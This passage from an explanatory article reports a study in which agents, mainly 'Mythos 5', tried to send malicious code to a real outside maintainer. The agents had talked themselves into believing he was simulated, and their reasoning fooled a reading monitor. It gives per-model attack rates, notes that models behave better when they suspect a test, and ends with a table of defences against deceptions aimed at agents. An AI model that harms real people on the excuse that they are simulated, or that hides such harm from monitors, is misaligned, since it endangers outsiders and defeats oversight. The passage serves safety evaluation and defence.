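The replays can't establish what the model believed in July. A direct question may prompt caution that the model lacks during a long task, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its actions. The replayed surroundings were also fake, so a model that suspected this would have been right. In only 9% of the replays, Mythos 5 considered that its tool results might be simulated, so this is a small problem for the result. The problem was large for GPT-6 Astra, which Järviniemi and colleagues left out of their main comparison.

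Mythos 5's reasons for calling the maintainer fake also show what happens when an agent collects clues without comparing hypotheses. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid reason. Several would fit into Heuer's table as evidence that can't separate the explanations:

| Supposed sign that the maintainer was fake | Why it doesn't help |
|---|---|
| The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant | Many human developers use such assistants |
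| The maintainer's profile invited contributions | Real projects often do |
| The project matched the theme of the exercise | Mythos 5 had found it by searching for that theme |
| A proper exercise would never target a real outsider | This assumes that the exercise included the attack |
| The date was 2026 | It was 2026 |
| Independent sources agreed with one another | Agreement is evidence that the world is real |

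Every invalid reason supported the conclusion that allowed the attack. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 also described the maintainer as simulated more often. To see whether new evidence explained this, Järviniemi and colleagues gave another model, Claude Opus 5, the record of tool calls and results without Mythos 5's reasoning, and asked how much likelier each observation was if the maintainer was part of the exercise than if not. Opus 5 judged that the evidence counted against the maintainer being part of the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, favoured neither possibility in six, and supported it in one.

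That comparison resembles a small trial of competing hypotheses on a language model. It suggests giving the question to a second model that has no plan to defend. In another experiment, the researchers told models to investigate whether the maintainer was real before reporting. Mythos 5 always concluded that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models usually concluded that the maintainer was real. Telling a model to investigate isn't enough if it bends the evidence. This result has the same weakness as the replays, though, because it came from a simulation and it isn't clear what an unbiased model should have concluded.

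Provenance checks did no better in a wider set of 100 simulated exercises. In one passage, Mythos 5 took a valid security certificate as proof that it had reached the real GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In another, it correctly dismissed the certificate as a product of the simulator. An agent can't verify its environment with a tool that the environment's builder controls.

Across the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Newer Claude models did so in 1% or fewer, but they also recognised more often that someone was testing their alignment (whether they act as intended), which may partly explain the drop. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it is hard to tell what it would do on the real internet.

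Models also sometimes suspect they are in a simulation during ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for internal use. At that rate, a purchasing assistant that handles 10,000 real tasks a year would suspect a simulation in about 76 of them. Most of these suspicions may be harmless, but an assistant that acted on one could send a real password to a stranger or order gloves nobody needs.

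The safest response to suspicion is therefore to become more careful. An agent usually loses little by treating a simulation as real, but it can hurt people if it assumes a real situation is simulated. For the same reason, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model has said its surroundings are fake.

The same excuse may also mislead a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed one of the earlier incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning made the attack look legitimate. Limits outside the model don't depend on its reasoning. AISI has since tightened the isolation and monitoring of its tests, and Anthropic reports that open internet access is no longer standard in them.

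### Matching defences to deceptions

The table's ratings are inferences from how each defence works. Experiments on agents directly support only a few of them, mainly the ratings for injected commands and, to a lesser extent, the rating for wider searching against false documents. "Separation" means designs such as CaMeL.

| Deception and example | Detectors and training | Separation | Provenance checks | Independent cross-checking | Human approval |
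|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking: a missing recall notice | No help | No help | No help | Strong if another source has the notice | Weak; the manager sees no gap |
| Repackaging: a converter that copies contracts | Weak | Helps by limiting what the tool receives | Weak; the developer may be genuine | Helps if someone else inspects the tool | Weak; the description looks harmless |
| Dazzling: a confusing 900-page file | No help | Weak | No help | Helps if a clearer source exists | Helps if the agent reports its doubt |
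| Mimicking: a forged order | Helps, but adaptive attacks can succeed | Strong | Strong if real senders sign | Helps if the agent can ask the supposed sender | Helps if the manager sees the action |
| Inventing: a false test report | No help | No help | Exposes a forged author, not a lying one | Strong if the source is independent | Helps if the manager sees the evidence |
| Decoying: praise for an inadequate tool | Weak | Helps if the plan names the tool in advance | No help | Helps if the agent tests the claim | Weak |
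| Conditioning: a tool that turns harmful | Weak | Helps by limiting the damage | Strong at detecting a changed tool | Weak | Weak if approval has become routine |
| Feint: a crude command beside a false rating | May catch only the command | Stops the command, not the rating | No help if the rating's author is genuine | Strong against the false rating | Weak if the warning absorbs attention |
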